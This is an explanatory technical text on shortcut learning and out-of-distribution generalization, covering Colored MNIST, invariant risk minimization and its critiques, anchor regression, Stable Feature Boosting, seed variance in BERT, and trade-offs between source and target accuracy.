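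DFR had almost no effect on Squares and slightly lowered worst-group accuracy for blond hair. Delzer and Bender give several reasons. The refitting set had only 32 images, 8 per group, which was too few to represent the variety of faces in each group. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images, but Delzer and Bender took theirs from the training set so that every method would have the same data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was too small to change the weights much. On Follicles, where DFR did well, the refitting set had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

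For Squares, Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may come too late in the network to separate two features as simple as foreground and background brightness. The CFKD result is evidence against this, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in their experiments. The extractor must therefore have represented the square's brightness, and DFR lacked suitable examples to train the last layer to use it. CFKD had a large advantage because its second network had learned from balanced data that DFR never received.

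Better tuning would not easily have solved the problem. With two validation images in a minority group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, too coarse a measure for choosing between models. Setting images aside for DFR, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, would have left fewer than eight examples of each minority group for training the extractor.

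## Colored MNIST: why the best feature depends on the target

The best weights for a network's last layer depend on how reliable each feature is in the target. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, an image dataset with one invariant feature and one shortcut, and chose how reliable each one is.

They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made each example in three steps:

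1. Give the image a provisional label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Give the digit the colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0) with probability p, and the other colour otherwise.

The shape of the digit therefore gives the right label 75% of the time in every dataset made this way. Colour gives the right label with probability p, which is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training *environments* (datasets collected under different conditions) and 0.1 in the target. Shape is an invariant and causal feature, because the label comes from the digit. Colour is a shortcut feature and an effect of the label.

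A small network trained with ERM correctly classified 87.4% of the images in the training environments and 17.1% of those in the target. A network trained on greyscale copies correctly classified 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively.

### The best rule for each target

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that a Colored MNIST image carries the same information as the digit and its colour taken separately. The label flips are random, so the only facts that help predict the label are the image's colour and which half of the digits it belongs to.

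Shape multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 0.75/0.25, or 3. Colour multiplies the odds of the matching label by p/(1 − p). When shape and colour disagree, the larger factor decides. At p = 0.9 colour's factor is 9, so the best rule always follows colour, and at p = 0.6 it is only 1.5, so the best rule always follows shape. Below p = 0.5 a red digit is evidence for the label 0, and below p = 0.25 the best rule reads the colours in reverse. The highest possible accuracy for a known p is therefore

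$$\max(p,\; 0.75,\; 1-p).$$

| p | Shape alone | Colour alone | Best possible | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 90% | 90% | follow colour |
| 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 80% | follow colour |
| 0.7 | 75% | 70% | 75% | follow shape |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 75% | follow shape |
| 0.3 | 75% | 30% | 75% | follow shape |
| 0.1 | 75% | 10% | 90% | reverse colour |

No fixed rule is best in every row. The images whose colour matches the label are the majority group, and p is their share. Shape is 75% accurate in both the majority and the minority, while colour is 100% accurate in the majority and 0% accurate in the minority. Colour is therefore more accurate than shape when the majority makes up more than 75% of the target.

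The accuracy of any fixed rule is linear in p because it is a weighted average of the rule's accuracies on the two groups. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) measured an ERM network on eleven targets. Its accuracy was 97.5% at p = 1, 52.5% at p = 0.5 and 7.6% at p = 0, and the other eight results lie close to the line through these three.

A developer who does not know p may want the rule with the highest guaranteed accuracy, meaning the highest minimum over all the values of p that seem possible. Shape guarantees 75%, because its accuracy is the same at every p. At p = 0.5, colour does not help predict the label and no rule exceeds 75%. The same limit applies at every p from 0.25 to 0.75, so no rule can guarantee more than 75% if the possible values include any of these. The limit also holds if the only possible values are 0.1 and 0.9. A rule's accuracy at 0.5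 is the average of its accuracies at those two values, so they cannot both exceed 75%.

However, if p is certain to stay above 0.75, colour is the better feature even in the worst case. For a target between the two training environments, for example, colour is at least 80% accurate.

### Better probabilities with the same accuracy

Colour can be useful even when it never changes the predicted label. At p = 0.7 the best rule follows shape, and a classifier that sees only shape assigns its answer a probability of 75% every time. A classifier that also sees colour can assign 87.5% when shape and colour agree, which happens in 60% of images, and 56% when they disagree. Both classifiers are right 75% of the time, but only the second one's probabilities separate safer answers from doubtful ones, which would help a doctor who refers doubtful cases to a colleague. Its log loss, the average of −ln(probability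 given to the true label), is 0.50 instead of 0.56.

The improvement depends on p. If p is 0.1 in the target and the classifier still uses p = 0.7, its accuracy stays at 75% because its predictions still follow shape. But the predictions it gives 87.5% probability are right only 25% of the time. A shortcut can therefore make a model's probabilities wrong in a new target without changing its accuracy.

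### The case for invariance

Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so accuracy alone gives no reason to reject it. But colour's reliability differs between the environments while shape's does not, and this is the evidence against colour. Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling and shuffling data before training, as developers usually do, destroys this evidence. They compare invariance to a law of physics. If a falling apple and the planets obey the same equation, the equation will probably hold elsewhere too.

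Their method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), keeps the environments separate. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

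The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best one on the features Φ extracts in every training environment. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best classifier gives a red digit a 90% probability of label 1 in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best classifier gives the label indicated by the shape a 75% probability in both environments, which satisfies the constraint. A representation that discards everything also satisfies it, but has a higher loss, so the IRM solution uses shape.

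Solving this exactly is hard, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simplified version, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to the average loss. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the target, not far below the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach.

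The theoretical argument for invariance concerns the worst case. Arjovsky and colleagues consider every target that an intervention on the variables could produce, provided that the causal relations contain no loops, the average outcome for given values of its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in the outcome stays within a finite range. A predictor minimizes worst-case error over these targets if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the outcome. An intervention can make any other feature arbitrarily misleading.

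Optimizing for the worst training environment still favours colour over shape, because even there colour is right 80% of the time, more often than shape. Group DRO, which trains this way, had a target accuracy of 29.0% in Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, compared with 27.9% for ERM and 69.7% for IRM.

The guarantee is only as relevant as the targets it covers, which include an environment with the colours reversed. A developer who can rule out such environments loses accuracy by using only shape, because colour is then guaranteed to be 80% accurate.

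### Objections to IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM finds the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than shortcut features, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are two environments and two shortcuts. For one label, the shortcuts average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. The signs are reversed for the other label, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each shortcut changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 in both. The sum satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the loss, so IRM uses it. In a target where the averages for that first label are −3 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label.

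Colored MNIST has one shortcut and two environments, so it meets this requirement. Photographs may have thousands of shortcuts, but few datasets have thousands of environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts on inputs that resemble the training data and uses them everywhere else. With many shortcut features, the IRM penalty is almost zero for this predictor, and it matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training examples. On a target far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ERM model, and if the shortcuts reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that IRM's objective does not rule out such a predictor, though training might not find it. The construction also relies on targets with unfamiliar shortcut values, which Colored MNIST lacks because every combination of shape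 and colour appears in training.

IRMv1 also has a weakness, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates with a modified Colored MNIST. In this version, shape is right 90% of the time in every environment, and colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table compares three predictors, where "simplified IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows. Predictions range from −1 to 1, with positive values for the label that shape indicates, and the loss is half the squared error.

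| | ERM | Exact IRM | Simplified IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when colour agrees with shape | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when colour disagrees | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at p = 0.8 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at p = 0.75 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at p = 0.1 (target) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's loss in the target, but ERM's predictions give 0.30. All three predictors follow shape, so they are equally accurate, and colour affects only their confidence. Simplified IRM depends on colour more than ERM does. Its condition requires only that rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss, and simplified IRM's predictor satisfies it at every value of p. Adding training environments would not exclude this predictor, and simplified IRM still selects it as long as colour is right more than 72% of the time in each environment.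 When the researchers trained real networks on images with these reliabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same loss in the target.

Small samples are also a problem, because even an invariant feature's measured reliability differs slightly between environments. In one calculation, changes of half a percentage point or less left simplified IRM with a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there is no principled way to choose λ. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for their IRM network partly by its accuracy in the target, which a developer normally cannot measure. On the original dataset, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower target loss than ERM among networks with randomly chosen settings. But the network with the best IRMv1 objective in training did worse in the target than always predicting zero.

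When there are several invariant features, even exact IRM can rely on one that works poorly in the target. Suppose an animal's horns and hooves each identify it reliably when visible. If the horns are visible more often in the training photographs, IRM will favour them, and its accuracy will drop in a target where they are usually out of frame. The same paper proves that this can happen with a pair of artificial features.

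Results on other datasets are mixed at best. On another set of coloured digits, from *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ERM under two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. Eastwood and colleagues found that, with proper tuning, ERM and IRM both reached 90.2% on Camelyon17's new hospital. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) conclude that methods of this kind still do not consistently beat ERM in fair comparisons. They attribute this to guarantees that assume many diverse environments, when real datasets have few. They also argue that a method can discard useful invariant information while trying to remove the shortcut.

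Arjovsky and colleagues argued that when people assign labels by looking at the images, ERM has a good chance of learning the relation between image and label because it tends to be stable. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy that accompanies an X-ray. Colored MNIST is the second kind of case because its random label flips make shape less reliable than colour in training.

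### Anchor regression: shifts of limited size

Between ERM, which prepares for no shift, and IRM, which prepares for unlimited ones, there is room for a compromise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed one for linear models. Their method needs an *anchor*, a variable that records a source of variation in the training data, such as the experimental batch or the location, and that none of the other variables affects. The method splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder, and chooses the coefficients b that minimize

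$$E\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(\text{part predicted by the anchor})^2\big].$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares, the linear form of ERM. A larger γ penalizes errors that differ systematically between batches or locations. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalized error equals the worst-case mean squared error over all shifts up to a certain size. γ determines that size, and the anchor's effects in the training data determine the possible directions of the shifts. The model needs the anchor only in training, and *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that the anchor is typically missing from the test data.

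One of their examples has an anchor A equal to +1 or −1, a hidden variable H that affects both the input X and the outcome Y, and noise of variance 1 throughout:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}.$$

In the target, a fixed shift t replaces A. A rule that predicts Y as bX then has a mean squared error of

$$(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

The causal coefficient, b = 1, removes t from the formula, so the error is 5 at every shift. Least squares gives b = 1.67 because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives b = 1.29, which has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.2.

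| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

Of these three rules, least squares is best for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression for shifts between 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal coefficient for anything larger. Choosing γ, like choosing a range for p in Colored MNIST, therefore requires judging how different the target could be, which can't be determined from the training data.

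The causal coefficient no longer has any advantage if the shift acts on the hidden variable H. In a second example of this kind, least squares and anchor regression both had lower errors than the causal coefficient at every shift size. The causal coefficient includes only the direct effect of X on Y and leaves out the information X carries about H, which becomes important when H shifts.

### Stable Feature Boosting: relearning the shortcut

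The table for Colored MNIST includes a third option besides using colour and ignoring it, which is to read colour in reverse. This works at p = 0.1, where colour is as informative as at p = 0.9. A developer with labelled target data could learn the reversal by refitting the last layer. Eastwood and colleagues propose *Stable Feature Boosting* (SFB), which learns it from unlabelled target data. CosMoS also uses unlabelled data, but it only selects among finished classifiers, so it could not read colour in reverse unless one of them already did.

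SFB first trains a classifier on the invariant feature, using a penalty such as IRM's, and learns separate features that capture the shortcut. In the target, the invariant classifier gives every image a *pseudo-label*, a guess used in place of the missing label. SFB then trains a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the shortcut alone, corrects it for the errors in the pseudo-labels, and combines it with the invariant classifier.

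Eastwood and colleagues prove that, as the unlabelled data grow, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the two features under three conditions:

- *Stability:* the invariant feature has the same relation to the label in the target as in the source.
- *Informativeness:* the invariant feature carries at least some information about the label in the target.
- *Complementarity:* among examples with the same label in the same environment, the invariant feature and the shortcut are independent.

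The correction works as follows. Let Ŷ be the pseudo-label, drawn at random with the probability that the invariant classifier assigns, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of correct pseudo-labels among examples whose true label is 0 and 1. For a shortcut value x,

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid x) + \varepsilon_0 - 1}{\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 - 1}.$$

In Colored MNIST the shape classifier assigns probabilities of 75% and 25%, so a pseudo-label drawn from them is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, SFB can calculate this figure from them without true labels. Suppose p is 0.1 in the target, so 10% of red digits have the label 1. Errors in the pseudo-labels move this share towards one half, so 40% of red digits receive the pseudo-label 1. The correction formula gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/(0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.1, the true share.

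SFB then multiplies the two classifiers' odds and divides by the overall odds of the label, which are 1 here. For a red digit from the upper half, the odds of label 1 are 3 based on shape and 1/9 based on colour. The product is 1/3, a 25% probability of label 1, so SFB predicts 0. SFB is 90% accurate in this target, even though the shape classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels is only 75% accurate.

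The invariant classifier can be weak, as long as it is better than chance. If it performed at chance, ε₀ + ε₁ would equal 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The closer the sum is to 1, the more unlabelled data SFB needs.

Trained networks came close to these theoretical values. The table gives accuracy in percent for several targets. "Plain pseudo-labels" means the researchers retrained the whole IRM network on its own predictions.

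| p | Best possible | ERM | IRM | IRM with plain pseudo-labels | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 34.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| 0.0 | 100 | 7.6 | 69.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

(The paper labels its targets below 0.5 as −0.6 to −1.0, but ERM's accuracies show that these stand for 0.4 to 0.) Plain pseudo-labels do almost as well as SFB when colour is very informative in either direction. At p = 0.5, where colour contains no information, they score 6 points lower than IRM, while SFB scores less than 1 point lower.

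In a separate test at p = 0.1, SFB reached 78.0% with one round of pseudo-labels and no corrections, and 83.4% with the bias correction. Also calibrating the invariant classifier raised this to 84.9%, and running five rounds raised it to 88.7%. Adaptation with true labels gave 89.0%. As with IRM, the researchers used target data to choose the training settings for Colored MNIST, but not the adaptation settings.

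The gains were smaller on more realistic images. PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. The adaptation step added between 2 and 3 points in each style. On Camelyon17, SFB reached 90.3% accuracy, less than a point from ERM and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues expect SFB to help only where invariance improves accuracy in the target, and invariance did not improve accuracy on Camelyon17.

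Complementarity is the hardest condition to check. Eastwood and colleagues show why it is necessary with an example in which the invariant feature and the shortcut are independent coin flips. In one target, the label is 1 only if both features are 1. In another, it is 1 only if the invariant feature is 1 and the shortcut is 0. The unlabelled data and the relation between the invariant feature and the label are the same in both targets, but when the invariant feature is 1, the shortcut indicates opposite labels. The shortcut would be unrelated to SFB's pseudo-labels, so SFB would not use a feature that could have made its predictions perfect.

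A variant of Colored MNIST shows that SFB can also do harm. Suppose colour in the target depends on the digit instead of the label, with 70% of digits 5 to 9 red and 70% of digits 0 to 4 green. Colour then adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. Among red digits, 60% have the label 1 and 60% receive the pseudo-label 1, but SFB's correction wrongly raises the estimate to 90%. SFB then relies on colour over shape, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

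In this target, shape and colour agree in 70% of the images, the same share as when colour matches the label with p = 0.9. The unlabelled images from the two targets look the same, yet SFB is 90% accurate in one and 60% in the other. Violations of complementarity are not always harmful. In one of Eastwood and colleagues' simulations, SFB improved accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% despite a violation. But a developer would need some labelled target images to know which case applies.

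## Many models from one training set: how majority and minority accuracy vary

Most of the classifiers compared so far differ because they were trained by different methods. Models trained by the same method on the same data can also perform differently on minority groups, because their starting weights and the order of their training examples are random. Both depend on the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

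### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 versions of the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. All the versions started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

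On new MultiNLI examples, the versions performed very similarly. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two versions gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were answered correctly by all 100 versions and 526 by none.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes three shortcuts. Each shortcut is a rule for answering that the first sentence implies the second:

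- *Lexical overlap:* answer yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence:* answer yes if the second sentence appears in the first as an unbroken run of words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- *Constituent:* answer yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

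For each rule, HANS has pairs where the rule gives the right answer, which correspond to a majority group, and pairs where it gives the wrong answer, which correspond to a minority group. The only possible answers are yes and no, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test pairs | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Subsequence gives the right answer | 98% | 99% | 100% |
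| Constituent gives the right answer | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent gives the wrong answer | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The versions differ most on pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on those that only swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor"). All versions did poorly on pairs with a passive sentence, where the highest score was 4%.

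Even the best of the 100 versions was hardly better than guessing on this group, so none mastered the grammar. But the better versions must have told the two kinds of pair apart to some extent, rather than just answering "no" more often, because every version still got at least 93% of the pairs right where lexical overlap works.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these models, which found that the more and less successful versions lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Within a basin, one can gradually change one model's weights into another's without the loss rising much. The seed therefore seems to lead training to one of two distinct solutions, and the weaker versions are not just undertrained versions of the stronger ones.

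### Underspecification

Such different models can have nearly the same accuracy on MultiNLI if the shortcut rarely fails there. If it fails on a share q of the source examples, raising minority accuracy by Δ points raises source accuracy by only qΔ points. For example, if q is 1%, raising minority accuracy from 5% to 55% adds half a point to source accuracy.

A half-point difference in accuracy between two versions is hard to detect. Two versions disagree on about 677 of the 9,815 test examples. If their true accuracy were the same, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and their scores would typically differ by up to 0.27 points. Among 100 such versions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.9 points between the highest and lowest scores, which is most of the 1.2-point gap that McCoy and colleagues observed.

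*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) confirms this by training the same size of BERT 1,000 times on a different language task. The 15% of runs with the best validation accuracy were only 0.09% more accurate than average on the test set. Choosing the best seed by validation accuracy therefore barely improved accuracy, even on new data from the same source.

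Researchers call this situation *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the objective do not determine which of several equally accurate solutions training will find. D'Amour and colleagues brought the term into use in 2020 to explain why models with the same accuracy on the source data can differ in accuracy on other data.

Suppose that in a simple variant of Colored MNIST, shape and colour each give the right label 90% of the time in the source, independently of each other. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a model that always follows shape and a model that always follows colour are both 90% accurate, and no rule does better. In a target where colour is right only 10% of the time, the shape model is still 90% accurate, but the colour model is only 10% accurate. Nothing in the source data favours either model, so small chance differences in training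 can decide which one is learned.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes underspecification from *misspecification*, where the training objective favours a solution that does worse in the target. The original Colored MNIST is misspecified, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments. Training with more random seeds can find a model that does better in the target if the problem is underspecified, but if it is misspecified, a developer would usually reject that model for its lower source accuracy.

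To reduce the variation between seeds, McCoy and colleagues suggest either using models with stronger built-in preferences among solutions or using training data that cover more of the relevant grammar. Covering more of the grammar raises q in the calculation above, so failures on the minority add more to the training loss and are easier to detect in validation.

### Five hundred models on a curve

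Developers also vary the architecture and the training settings, which changes accuracy more than varying the seed does. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models by ERM on each of six image datasets in *Accuracy on the Curve*, combining five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training durations. In their basic design, the source contains 90% majority and 10% minority images, and the target contains equal numbers of both, though the proportions differ between datasets.

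On a plot of minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the 500 models lay close to a single curve for each dataset. Liang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that other patterns are possible. If a developer tossed a biased coin for each image to decide which of two models labels it, the accuracies of this mixture would lie on the straight line between the two models. The trained models stayed well away from such lines.

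In the three datasets with a spurious correlation, the curve bends strongly and has a turning point. Majority and minority accuracy rise together on one side of it, but on the other side, models with higher majority accuracy have consistently lower minority accuracy.

Whether a developer notices the loss depends on the proportions. Suppose minority accuracy falls by k points for every point gained on the majority. With the 90/10 source and the 50/50 target,

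$$\text{change in source accuracy} = 0.9 - 0.1\,k, \qquad \text{change in target accuracy} = 0.5 - 0.5\,k.$$

For any k between 1 and 9, accuracy rises in the source and falls in the target. With a 95/5 source, as in Waterbirds, the upper limit on k is 19.

In the three datasets without a spurious correlation, some kinds of image are just rarer than others, such as cartoons among photographs. The curves for these datasets bend much less and become straight lines after a standard rescaling of the accuracies, whereas the curves for the other three datasets stay bent.

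To test whether the spurious correlation causes the bend, Liang and colleagues trained models on small pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses. The models had to classify each picture as something that moves by air or by land, and the shortcut was whether it showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 of each label, and 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the correlation between the label and the shortcut varied. The curve bent more as this correlation got stronger.

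The curve also appeared among models trained for the same number of passes through the data and among models without pretraining. On photographs of cats and dogs, it appeared with group DRO and IRM as well as ERM.

However, Liang and colleagues use the word "majority" differently in the datasets with a spurious correlation. In the cats and dogs dataset, 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors, and the "majority" is every indoor image, of either animal. A model can then gain on the majority and lose on the minority without using the background. Suppose a model ignores the background and correctly labels 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. With equal numbers of cats and dogs overall, and the same mix of animals in each setting as in training, it is 93.8% accurate indoors and 86.2% accurate outdoors. If it then labels more images "cat" and gets 97% of cats and 82% of dogs right,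 its accuracy rises to 95.2% indoors and falls to 83.8% outdoors.

Liang and colleagues' own theorem describes this effect. It assumes that, for a given label, the image does not depend on the setting, and it finds that the accuracy gap equals

$$\frac{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)}{P(Z=1)\,P(Z=0)}\;\left|\pi_1-\pi_0\right|\;\left|\text{TPR}-\text{TNR}\right|.$$

Here Y is the label, Z is the setting, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class found in the majority setting, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on each class. For the first model in the example, this gives 1 × 0.76 × 10, or 7.6 points. A classifier that satisfies the assumption cannot exploit the background, so the theorem cannot explain errors that come from a shortcut.

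Their simulation is better evidence about shortcuts, because it defines the majority as the examples on which the shortcut matches the label. It trains logistic regression models on artificial data much like those of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. The curve appeared again, and it bent more when the shortcut and the label were more strongly correlated. But once the models converged, both accuracies rose to nearly 100% and the curve shrank to a point. So the simulated curve consists of models at different stages of training, which fits the finding that networks learn shortcuts first. On photographs, however, the curve was visible at every stage.

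### Camelyon17: the best model in the source and the best in the target

Teney and colleagues looked for trade-offs in Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue and are tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. This shift is natural, since nobody designed the data to make a shortcut reverse.

They started from ten networks the benchmark's creators had trained with different seeds. They froze each network's feature extractor and retrained its last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models. All models from one network therefore have the same features.

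ERM models from one network tend to resemble each other, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that makes classifiers differ on purpose. It trains 24 last layers g₁ to g₂₄ together and adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here h is the list of features for image x. The gradient ∇g_i shows which changes in the features would most raise the score that classifier i gives its predicted label. The product of two gradients is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so the extra term, weighted by λ, pushes the classifiers to use different features. Repeating this for every network, seed and duration gave 24,000 more models.

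The original ten ERM networks had similar source accuracies but differed in target accuracy, which is the pattern of underspecification. In most of them, longer retraining slightly raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range, which made the pattern easier to see. Models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy up to a point, beyond which target accuracy fell. The most accurate models in the source were therefore not the most accurate in the target. This pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others.

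These models are limited because they are all linear classifiers on frozen features. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 build in knowledge about the task, and so exceed both the highest source and the highest target accuracy in their experiments. The trade-off between the two accuracies holds for one set of features and one way of training. Better features can improve both at once, as the ConvNeXt did on Waterbirds.

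Teney and colleagues also trained models without the diversity method on five other datasets, and in four they found some inverse relation between source and target accuracy. It was clear for Waterbirds and for classifying abstracts of scientific papers by subject, where the target data came from a different period. On CivilComments, it was stronger when they trained the whole network than when they trained only the last layer. On yearbook portraits, it appeared only among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, used to predict hospital readmission, source and target accuracy mostly rose together.

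### Choosing a model by validation accuracy

Developers usually set aside part of the source data as a validation set and use the score on it to choose a model and decide when to stop training. On Waterbirds and the scientific abstracts, the model with the highest source accuracy differed from the one with the highest target accuracy, both among stopping points within a single training run and between methods. On Waterbirds, choosing by source accuracy would favour Chen and colleagues' ERM model over their JTT model, although JTT is more accurate on a target with equal numbers of majority and minority images.

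Selecting models by validation accuracy can also hide the trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only their ERM models with ten passes of retraining and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the inverse relation disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with nearly equal source accuracies and varied target accuracies. They criticize a 2023 benchmark study by Lynch and colleagues on similar grounds. That study reported no correlation between source and target accuracy, but it had tuned every method for source accuracy, so all of them scored 98–99% there. With so little variation, a correlation would have been almost impossible to see.

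Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions, and Liang and colleagues recommend plotting majority against minority accuracy for all candidate models. Both methods require labelled minority or target examples, but a few are enough to detect a large gap. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n examples is at most 50/√n percentage points, or 10 points for 25 examples. Twenty-five examples are therefore enough to distinguish a BERT version with 5% accuracy on the lexical overlap group from one with 55%. Reliably measuring the 11-point gap between ERM and JTT on minority birds would take a few hundred images.

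### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), however, reported that on many benchmarks, including some from WILDS, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation is close to a straight line after a *probit transform*, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so equal steps on the new scale correspond to fewer percentage points near 100%.

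Written as a condition, accuracy on the line holds if there is a number a such that every model f satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for a small ε, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. If a is positive, the most accurate model in the source is also the most accurate in the target, or close to it, and a developer can concentrate on source accuracy. Later studies supported this advice. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) compared many networks on many datasets and found several patterns, including flat and vertical ones, but never a trade-off.

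Mania and Sra (2020), as summarized by Teney and colleagues, proposed that a line appears when source and target contain similar examples with similar frequency, and when a more accurate model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. Shortcuts break the second condition. For example, a model that has learned the background rule fails on a waterbird on land, which a cruder model might have gotten right by chance.

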